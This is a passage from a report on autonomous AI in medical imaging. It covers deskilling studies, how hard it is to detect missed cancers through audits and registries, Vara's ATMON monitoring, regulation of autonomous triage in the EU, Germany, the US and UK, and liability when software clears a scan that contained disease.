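A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of colonoscopies in the three periods. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this final rate was no better or worse than the rate before AI.

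The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they performed the unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their results for experienced doctors make a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely, but don't rule out a smaller one.

Training with AI might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual ability could easily explain the result.

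In all three studies, AI supported a doctor who examined every patient, so keeping a clinician in every case would not prevent loss of skill. Partial autonomy might protect some skills if clinicians read the remaining cases without AI, as they do under CoDoC. Under AITIC's approach, radiologists would risk losing skill both because they would see no clearly normal exams and because they would have AI support on all the others.

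A hospital could keep a training set of past cases with known outcomes, including many that the software would have cleared. Trainees could then see the full range of normal images and get immediate feedback, which ordinary screening rarely provides. But people may read a training set differently from live cases, and trainees who knew that most of the set was normal might look less carefully.

Mixing some cleared exams back into the ordinary list, without labelling them, would reduce that problem. If AITIC's radiologists had double-read a random 5% of the cleared exams, they would have given up 5% of the saved readings, or about 2,000.

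Experienced clinicians could also rotate through periods of reading full lists without AI. Alternating between aided and unaided cases may not be enough, because doctors in the Polish study were already doing that when their detection rate fell. Longer periods without AI might work better, though the Norwegian trial did not test rotation.

Rotation would also keep radiologists used to reading full lists in case the software has to be switched off, but the service would still need enough staff to read them. Standard double reading would require 2.7 times as many readings as AITIC's AI strategy, so a service that had reduced its staff to match the smaller workload would need more staff before it could go back.

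## How would anyone notice that the AI was missing disease?

When software clears a mammogram that contains a cancer, nobody has a reason to look at the image again until the woman finds a lump or her next screening reveals the tumour. If she has moved away by then, the service may never link the cancer to the earlier exam. The software could therefore get worse for a long time while the service's own records looked normal.

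The AI's misses are easier to detect when a clinician also reads the exams. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers in exams that the AI viewer had tagged as normal, so those errors could be counted. Cancers that the radiologist also overlooks still go unrecorded. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), advises hospitals to track how often AI and clinicians disagree, which is impossible for exams that only the AI has assessed.

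Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where the true answer becomes known only for the cases that a model passes on. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining a model on those cases alone can make it worse. In a medical version of the paper's extreme example, two groups of patients are all ill, but the model sends only the smaller group, a tenth of the total, for testing. After retraining on the test results, it classifies the other nine-tenths as healthy with as much confidence as its design allows. Real programs are unlikely to fail so completely, but a developer who retrained one only on exams that radiologists had read would give it no examples of the cancers it had cleared.

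Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for finding such errors after launch, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

### Re-reading a sample

The most direct check is for radiologists to re-read a random sample of cleared exams, but missed cancers are so rare that the sample has to be very large. If a proportion *p* of cleared exams contain a missed cancer, the chance of finding none in *n* exams is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate when an audit finds no missed cancers. A service that re-reads 1,000 cleared exams and finds none can rule out only miss rates above about 1 in 330. AITIC's rate was 11 in 19,917, or about 1 in 1,800, so software that missed cancers five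 times as often could still pass the audit.

Suppose a service wants to know whether its miss rate has risen above AITIC's. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise. The table uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare events vary by chance.

| Rise in the miss rate | Cleared exams to re-read | Missed cancers that raise the alarm |
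|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16,400 | 15 |
| Threefold | 5,500 | 7 |
| Fivefold | 2,000 | 4 |
| Tenfold | 540 | 2 |

Detecting a doubling in the rate of missed cancers takes more than 16,000 re-read exams, among which radiologists would expect to find about 9 cancers at the old rate and 18 at the new one. A small hospital where the AI clears 5,000 exams a year and radiologists re-read a tenth of them would need over 30 years. Re-reading every cleared exam would still take more than three years, and would cancel out all the work the AI saved. By re-reading a tenth, the hospital could notice a tenfold rise in about 13 months, so its audit would protect patients against a breakdown but not against a gradual decline.

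These numbers are optimistic because they are calculated as if AITIC's rate were exact and the service tested its count only once. Eleven cancers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,600. A service that checked its count every month would have more chances of a false alarm, so it would need a higher alarm level and more exams.

Detection also depends on how well the exams are re-read. For 10 of AITIC's 11 cancers, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the disease. A single auditor would on average have found about 6 of the 11, and would need to re-read about 30,000 exams to detect a doubling in missed cancers. Mixing the sample, unlabelled, into the auditors' ordinary lists also helps.

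More accurate software needs a larger audit because misses are rarer. Among PRAIM's tagged exams, the miss rate was 45 in 262,055, and detecting a doubling would take about 53,000 exams. Misses are more common with chest X-rays. Storey's group found about 1 significant miss in 400 cleared X-rays, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 3,600 X-rays.

Hospitals can pool their audits to reach such numbers sooner, but a fault at one hospital is then harder to see in the combined results. Auditors can also choose more of the riskier exams just below the threshold, as long as they still sample the lowest scores. Otherwise they would never see a cancer that the software had confidently rated as normal.

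### Waiting for the cancer registry

A service can match its cleared exams against a cancer registry, which records everyone diagnosed in a region or country. This checks every cleared exam without anyone having to reread it, and finds cancers that an auditor would have overlooked.

Noticing missed cancers is slow because the cancers have to appear first. Women in the MASAI trial attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post, and the investigators published the interval cancer results in January 2026. In Britain, Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up. By the time such results arrive, the hospital may be using different software, since developers update their products regularly, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

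Kelly and colleagues also found that local databases can be missing interval cancers, and they had to add known cases to match the rates in a national system. A service that relied on its local records could mistake missing data for good results.

Even a complete registry cannot show whether the software was at fault. Some tumours grow after the screening, so a radiologist has to return to the old mammogram and judge whether the cancer was already visible. Knowing that a cancer followed makes a suspicious spot easier to find than it would be on a first reading. Registries also help less with chest X-rays, because they would reveal a missed lung tumour but not a missed pneumonia.

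### Watching scores and recall rates

Dolin and colleagues propose separate statistical tests for whether the data have changed and whether the software has become less accurate. A service can tell whether the data have changed much sooner, because every exam has a score on the day it is taken.

AITIC's software cleared 64% of exams. In batches of 1,000, that share would rarely vary by more than 3 percentage points by chance, so a jump to 70% would stand out in any service that screens 1,000 women a week. The cause could be harmless, such as a younger group of women, but the service would know to investigate.

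Scores can also look normal while the software misses cancers. In the Swiss comparison by Blum and colleagues, the program flagged 23.5% of exams from the Siemens machine but only 5.0% from the Philips machine at the same threshold. Simple monitoring would have caught that difference. With a separate threshold for each machine, the program flagged 12.9% and 8.4%. Those figures don't look alarming, but the program still missed 8 of 33 cancers on the Philips machine.

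Recall rates are another early signal. In their silent run at two London services, Kelly and colleagues aimed for the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first human reader. Even after they adjusted the thresholds, the AI at one service recalled 10% of women, compared with 4.7% for the human reader. The rates varied so much from week to week that real changes were hard to distinguish from chance. The original thresholds were based on images from 2016, and human readers had become more selective since then, so the benchmark had also changed.

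A programme can learn little about the exams its AI clears from the number of cancers it finds. The AI strategy in AITIC found 228 cancers. If the software had cleared 22 cancers instead of 11, the total would have been 217, but chance alone can move a count of that size by about 30 in either direction.

### After a new machine or an update

Trouble is most predictable when equipment or software changes, and the Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to be particularly vigilant then. It also asks them to keep an inventory listing the current version of each AI product and the year they installed it. Exact dates would be more useful, because staff could then check whether a shift in scores began with an update.

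The imaging equipment's software can be updated while the AI stays the same. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examined the effect of such an update on ultrasound scans that measure the stiffness of breast lumps. Only some diagnostic models performed well on images from the updated software.

Before installing a new version of the AI, a hospital can run it on stored exams with known outcomes and see which cancers it would clear. This test takes little time and can include hundreds of cancers. It does not work for a new mammography machine, because the stored images came from the old one. It is safer for radiologists to read every exam from the new machine until the AI's scores have settled. If a new threshold does not fully correct the shift in scores, Kelly and colleagues expect that the AI may need retraining.

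### What is known about ATMON?

ATMON is the monitoring system behind Vara's certificate. According to Vara, it sets each site's operating point, the threshold at which the software acts. It then tracks changes in mammography hardware, system health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside defined limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

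Such a system could plausibly catch a new machine or a faulty update within days. A slow rise in missed cancers would be much harder to catch because it barely changes detection rates. Re-reading a sample of cleared exams would address this directly, but Vara's announcements do not mention doing so.

The evidence for how well ATMON works consists almost entirely of Vara's own claims. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* attributes its description of the system to Vara. The company's announcements do not give the limits, how many alarms there have been, how many were false, or how long any fault lasted before ATMON reacted. PRAIM did not test whether monitoring could make autonomous use safe.

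Vara says that ATMON builds on seven years of monitoring every case, beginning with its first clinical use in Germany in 2019. That experience is relevant, but radiologists were still reading the exams that the software classified as normal, and their findings could reveal its mistakes. A site that adopts autonomous triage no longer gets those findings.

The company does handle enough exams for a proper audit. German screening sites run more than 250,000 exams a month through its software. If the software finalised half of them and radiologists re-read a random 5% of those, that would be about 6,250 re-reads a month, enough to detect a doubling of PRAIM's miss rate across the whole network in eight or nine months.

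Returning a site to full reading protects only the women who attend afterwards. Women whose exams the software cleared after the fault began but before the alarm would still have a result of "normal", so a programme also needs a rule for re-reading recent exams.

### Auditing ChestLink

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding patterns in a program's errors, which can help explain why it misses disease. Auditors define what the program is for, list what could go wrong and rank each risk by severity, frequency and the chance of catching it in time. They then study known errors, check how the program performs in groups of patients who may be at higher risk and test it on deliberately difficult images. Finally, they decide whether to change the threshold, restrict the program's use or withdraw it, and plan the next audit.

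In one worked example, a program for detecting hip fractures had an error rate of 2.5%. An auditor who reviewed the errors noticed that many involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditor then labelled all such cases in the data and found that the program was wrong in half of them.

An audit of ChestLink's chest X-ray reporting would start from the fact that no radiologist is involved. Most misses would be unlikely to be caught, because only the doctor who requested the X-ray might question a normal result. Auditors could examine the 15 serious misses found in the comparison by Vadera and colleagues in Birmingham. AuntMinnie reports that the X-rays came from both inpatients and outpatients, so auditors could check whether the misses cluster in either group. They could also check whether the misses involve one kind of lesion or one X-ray machine.

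Fifteen misses can suggest that the AI is weaker in one group of patients, but they are too few to establish it. If 10 came from inpatients and 5 from outpatients, and ChestLink had cleared equal numbers of each, chance could easily explain the difference. Auditors would have to re-read more of the cleared inpatient X-rays to find out. For breast screening, Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 10,000 to 15,000 exams from each subgroup. Their two months of live data were not enough, and services often lacked complete records of ethnicity. Kundu (2025) found that a mammography AI did notably worse in certain subgroups, and used a method that issues an alert when performance drifts.

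If the audit confirmed a weakness, the hospital could send that group's X-rays to radiologists. Liu and colleagues warn that excluding patients from a program can create a two-tier service. With ChestLink, radiologists would still read the excluded patients' X-rays, but those patients might wait longer for a report.

Oxipit describes a staged introduction that includes some of these steps. ChestLink first runs in the background while radiologists report every X-ray, and the company and the hospital analyse the mismatches together. Once ChestLink reports by itself, periodic audits continue.

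Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the program. How quickly a hospital can enforce a hard stop depends on how quickly it can measure performance. At the Birmingham rate of about 1 serious miss in 670 cleared X-rays, a hospital would have to re-read about 6,000 cleared X-rays to detect a doubling of that rate. If ChestLink cleared 500 X-rays a month, the hospital would have to re-read all of them for a year.

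## Who permits autonomous decisions, and who is liable for errors?

Since September 2026, Vara has been allowed to sell software in the European Union that finalises normal mammograms without a radiologist. Screening units in Germany, its home market, still cannot use it that way, because German rules require two doctors to read every screening mammogram. A device certificate is only one of four things an autonomous system usually needs. Clinical guidelines and radiation law must also allow it, licensing rules must not reserve the decision for a clinician, and someone must pay for it.

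| Permission | Vara's autonomous triage in Germany | IDx-DR in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | Yes, since September 2026 | Yes, since April 2018 |
| Clinical guidelines and radiation law | No: two doctors must read each mammogram | Yes: diabetes guidelines accept it, and it uses photographs, not X-rays |
| Professional licensing | Only authorised doctors may read screening mammograms | A clinician orders the test, but none has to interpret the images |
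| Payment | Statutory insurance covers screening that follows the national guideline | Clinics have had a billing code for autonomous retinal analysis since 2021 |

### What a device certificate covers

Regulators had approved devices for autonomous use before 2025, though Jia and colleagues wrote that year that none had been approved. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through its De Novo route for new kinds of device, as The Next Web notes, and ChestLink received its European certificate in 2022. A narrower claim, that no approved device decided some cases alone and advised a clinician on others, would have been more defensible. Vara's certificate now covers something close to that.

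In the EU, an independent assessment organisation called a notified body checks a device's safety and performance before certifying it. The device's risk class determines how strict the assessment is. Diagnostic software is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Vara's product is in Class IIb and the skin cancer program DERM is in Class III. Missed breast cancers and missed melanomas can both kill, so the classes are a poor guide to which product is riskier for patients.

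Jia and colleagues also want regulators to let hospitals and makers develop delegation criteria together after approval. They suggest building on the FDA's predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes future modifications and how it will test them. Hospitals need some freedom to adjust the criteria, because a threshold that suits one mammography machine can fail on another. But a change that let the software finalise cases for a new group of patients could take it beyond the uses the regulator had assessed.

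### Germany's two-doctor rule

German law allows X-ray screening of people without symptoms only where a specific regulation permits it. The federal environment ministry's breast screening regulation (*Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*, 2018) requires two qualified people to read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they must reach a final judgement together, normally with a third reader.

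A similar rule appears in the national screening guideline from the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides what Germany's statutory health insurance covers. In the consultation version published in July (G-BA, 2026), two doctors must read each exam without knowing the other's opinion. The doctor in charge of the local programme is responsible for the final assessment.

PRAIM was allowed under these rules because two radiologists still read every exam. Vara's certificate gives programmes the option of having only one radiologist read the exams that the software does not clear. If a programme using autonomous triage took that option, it would break the rules for those exams too.

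Neither body seems about to change the rule. The G-BA's consultation concerns lowering the starting age for screening from 50 to 45. The Bundesumweltministerium's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*, a draft amendment to the 2018 regulation, would make the same change and let doctors supervise some mammography staff remotely. The ministry expects the lower age limit to add about 600,000 exams a year to the current 3.5 million. This strengthens the case for saving radiologists' time, but the draft does not propose using AI to do it.

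The G-BA may be able to permit autonomous triage by issuing a new guideline, even if the ministry keeps its two-reader rule. The 2018 regulation treats its own requirements as met when screening follows the current version of the G-BA's guideline.

The G-BA would also have to reconsider the minimum reading volume for radiologists, who must normally read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year to keep their authorisation. PRAIM's software tagged about 57% of exams as normal. If it finalised that share, a radiologist would need a pool of about 11,500 women to have 5,000 exams left to read. Small screening units might struggle to keep enough qualified readers.

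European guidance is also cautious. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, in a version printed in July 2026, suggest using AI to support double reading but not replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty. Neither covers exams that no radiologist reads, but the panel is unlikely to favour these, given that it advises against relying on a single reader with AI.

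That advice is hard to reconcile with MASAI, in which one radiologist with AI read most exams and sensitivity rose. AuntMinnieEurope reports growing support for single-reader models, because many experts think there are too few radiologists to sustain double reading. Countries can depart from the European recommendations, and Vara hopes that a certified product will give guideline writers something concrete to assess.

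### Does the AI Act require a human?

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need a notified body's approval. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty for such devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. Vara describes human oversight in a company post as something the Act already requires, but its press release correctly places the duty in the future.

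Even then, a clinician will not have to approve every result. Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. The Act requires two people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, and not for medical AI.

Vara presents its monitoring system, ATMON, as the human oversight that the Act will require. But ATMON switches back to full reading automatically, so whether it satisfies Article 14 will probably depend on who receives its warnings and what they can do about them.

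Some systems may avoid the duty for longer. The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover a product already on the market in August 2028 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, so a screening program's obligations may depend on whether a public body runs the service.

The rules may change again. The Commission can now limit particular AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission's December 2025 proposal would go further and make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

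### The United States: several sets of rules

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 can exempt decision-support software from device regulation if the software advises health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its advice. A program that finalises cases could not use this exemption, because no clinician reviews its decisions. The exemption also does not cover software that analyses medical images, even after the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support in January 2026.

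A developer could not finalise normal X-rays under an existing clearance for triage, because FDA rules prohibit software in that class from removing cases from the reading queue. The developer would need separate authorisation, as IDx-DR did.

Even that would not be enough for mammograms, because the Mammography Quality Standards Act, a federal law from 1992, requires a qualified physician to interpret them. The FDA enforces this law too, but clearing a device does not change the requirement. A company that wanted to offer Vara's arrangement in America would therefore face much the same obstacle as in Germany.

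States license doctors and decide who may prescribe. Utah has used that power to relax its rules for AI pilots, but a state cannot waive federal device law. Texas, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that allows health practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care the same year, although licensed therapists can still use it for administrative work.

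American radiologists have little financial reason to adopt AI that works alone. According to DenseBreast-info, an educational website on breast screening, insurers do not pay separately for software that detects cancer on mammograms. Some clinics absorb the cost and others charge the patient. A radiologist who reads the exam can bill for the interpretation, but it is not clear who would receive that fee if software replaced the radiologist. IDx-DR, by contrast, has its own billing code, so a primary care clinic can be paid for a test it could not otherwise perform.

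### The United Kingdom: X-rays and photographs

Great Britain accepts medical devices with European certificates, so certification alone does not keep autonomous products out. It is less clear whether the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 permit autonomous evaluation of X-rays. They require hospitals to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure, and they assign the practical tasks to trained people authorised by the hospital. They do not explicitly allow software to perform the evaluation alone.

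These rules do not cover photographs of skin. This may help explain why some NHS services let DERM discharge patients, while radiologists still audited every chest X-ray that red dot cleared.

Flok Health obtained a different kind of permission for its AI physiotherapy by registering with England's Care Quality Commission as a care provider. The company is therefore answerable for the service as a clinic would be, which is clearer for patients than when a hospital uses another company's software.

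### How clinicians become liability sinks

Suppose a radiologist dismisses an AI warning about a faint shadow on a woman's scan, and she is later found to have cancer. Her lawyers can use the record to show that the software was right and the radiologist overruled it. If the radiologist instead follows a false warning and she has an unnecessary biopsy, the radiologist is still responsible.

Lawton and colleagues (2024) argued that this arrangement can make clinicians "liability sinks", who take the blame for an AI's errors without enough understanding or control to prevent them. Clinicians would only check the software but remain legally accountable for its advice. Tom Lawton also worked with Jia on the proposal for autonomous decision support, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view.

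Jia and colleagues object that clinicians may be held liable when they cannot evaluate the AI's output, but they don't object to clinician liability in general. A doctor who ignores an obvious tumour should not escape blame by pointing to the software. But some warnings are hard to judge, such as those in the London screening study where the AI correctly recalled a woman with cancer but did not mark the cancer correctly.

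Courts have had few chances to decide such cases, so the best evidence comes from mock juries. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. When the AI had found the bleed, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 56% when the radiologist had not used AI and 50% when the AI had also missed it. The cancer results followed a similar pattern.

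These were short written cases, and a real jury would hear experts from both sides. Still, the experiment suggests that AI support increases radiologists' legal risk when they disagree with it. Some radiologists might respond by following every warning, as two in the brain aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to do. This would protect them but harm healthy patients.

The three routes that Jia and colleagues propose would change who is exposed:

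- **AI only:** no frontline clinician makes the decision, but clinicians who audit cases for the software's maker could become liability sinks instead.
- **Clinician only:** the clinician has ordinary responsibility for a decision made without AI.
- **Clinician and AI together:** the clinician remains liable, but should be better informed because the software explains its prediction and may show only confident abnormal results.

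Sharing decisions with AI may protect clinicians from liability less than they hope. Earlier experiments found that explanations do not reliably help people spot wrong advice. A radiologist also looks worst in court after wrongly dismissing a confident AI prediction that a scan is abnormal.

### Who pays when no clinician looked?

Under partial autonomy, a woman whose cancer the software missed has no radiologist to sue. She could claim against the hospital if it chose unsuitable software, ignored the instructions or failed to monitor it. Her claim would be stronger against a hospital that kept using the software to clear exams after installing a mammography machine it had not been tested with than against one that had followed all its supplier's advice.

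She could also claim against the maker. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to show a defect or a causal link, a court can presume it. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date. The Commission had also planned an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

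The difficult question is whether missing one cancer makes the software defective. AITIC's program missed about one cancer for every 1,800 exams it cleared. If a maker had openly promised that performance and a regulator had accepted it, the software would have worked as intended even for the woman whose cancer it missed, and she might not win a claim against anyone. A woman whose radiologist missed a subtle cancer can face the same problem, because honest mistakes are not always negligent.

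British law is less clear, because lawyers disagree about whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software supplied without a physical product. Patients usually sue the NHS trust rather than the individual doctor, and a state scheme pays the compensation. An NHS doctor who becomes a liability sink therefore risks an investigation and damage to their career more than financial loss.

Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, accepts liability for the software's diagnoses when clinics use it correctly, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. Such commitments are useful only if the company can pay and the conditions are reasonable. A maker could refuse liability for a patient whom a nurse should not have tested, on the grounds that the clinic did not use the software correctly. If a hospital writes some of the delegation criteria, as Jia and colleagues suggest,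 the maker could also argue that the hospital's criteria caused the mistake.

Since 2019, American Medical Association (AMA) policy has held that developers of autonomous AI systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis, and that they should accept it and carry appropriate insurance. If an organisation forces doctors to use an AI system and so prevents them from reducing its risks, the AMA wants that organisation to be liable. This policy is compatible with the AMA chief executive's warning about AI that prescribes without a doctor, because the association can oppose a particular use of autonomous AI and still want the maker to pay for errors.

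A no-fault compensation scheme would avoid some of these disputes. Sweden and New Zealand have such schemes for many injuries from medical treatment. A screening programme could use part of the money it saves on reading to compensate women whose cancers the software missed. Compensation would not undo a delayed diagnosis, and the programme would still have to decide which cancers were visible at the time.

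### The case for a clinician on every decision

Supporters of human review want a person to answer for each decision. A doctor, unlike software, can explain a mistake to the patient, face questions from colleagues and lose the right to practise. The company that makes the software may be reluctant to discuss errors while it faces a lawsuit. The G-BA's guideline reflects this view by making a named doctor responsible for every woman's result.

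A person can arguably be responsible for a system without checking each result. Hospital laboratories already release many routine blood results automatically, under rules that a senior specialist has approved. But laboratories regularly test their machines with samples whose values they know, which quickly reveals many faults. A screening service has no equally quick way to discover that its software has started missing more cancers. Having a doctor sign every AI report, however, provides only nominal accountability if the doctor signs hundreds without properly looking at the images.

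Supporters also argue that a clinician can consider context. German rules require readers to consider a woman's previous mammograms. According to DenseBreast-info, only some AI tools do so, and those compare only areas they already find suspicious on the new images. They mostly miss cancers that look harmless but that a radiologist would notice because they are new. The website also reports that AI performs poorly in women who have had breast-conserving cancer treatment.

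Delegation criteria could solve part of this problem by sending women with previous breast surgery to a radiologist. Software is also improving, and Vara's current version can analyse up to three earlier rounds of images. These measures work for known weaknesses, but they are less convincing for a patient whose unusual circumstances the rules don't anticipate. Supporters of human review expect a doctor's judgement to matter most in such cases.

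Patients' wishes are a third reason. In a 2025 survey by Ozcan and colleagues of 518 patients at an American breast imaging centre, 71% wanted AI as a second reader alongside a radiologist, and only 4.4% accepted AI alone. If only 4.4% of patients agreed to autonomous reading, software that could clear 60% of exams would clear fewer than 3%.

Attitudes to medical AI depend on how it is used and on how researchers ask about it. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment, but 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening. The survey did not include a choice between an immediate AI result and a long wait for a doctor. In the ACCESS trial, young people with diabetes who were offered an immediate AI eye test were far more likely to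 complete it than others were to see a specialist.

A programme could let women choose a human reading, and data protection law may require something similar. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The exceptions are narrower for health data, and include explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. It is unclear whether a normal mammogram result counts as such a decision, though a missed cancer would significantly affect the woman.
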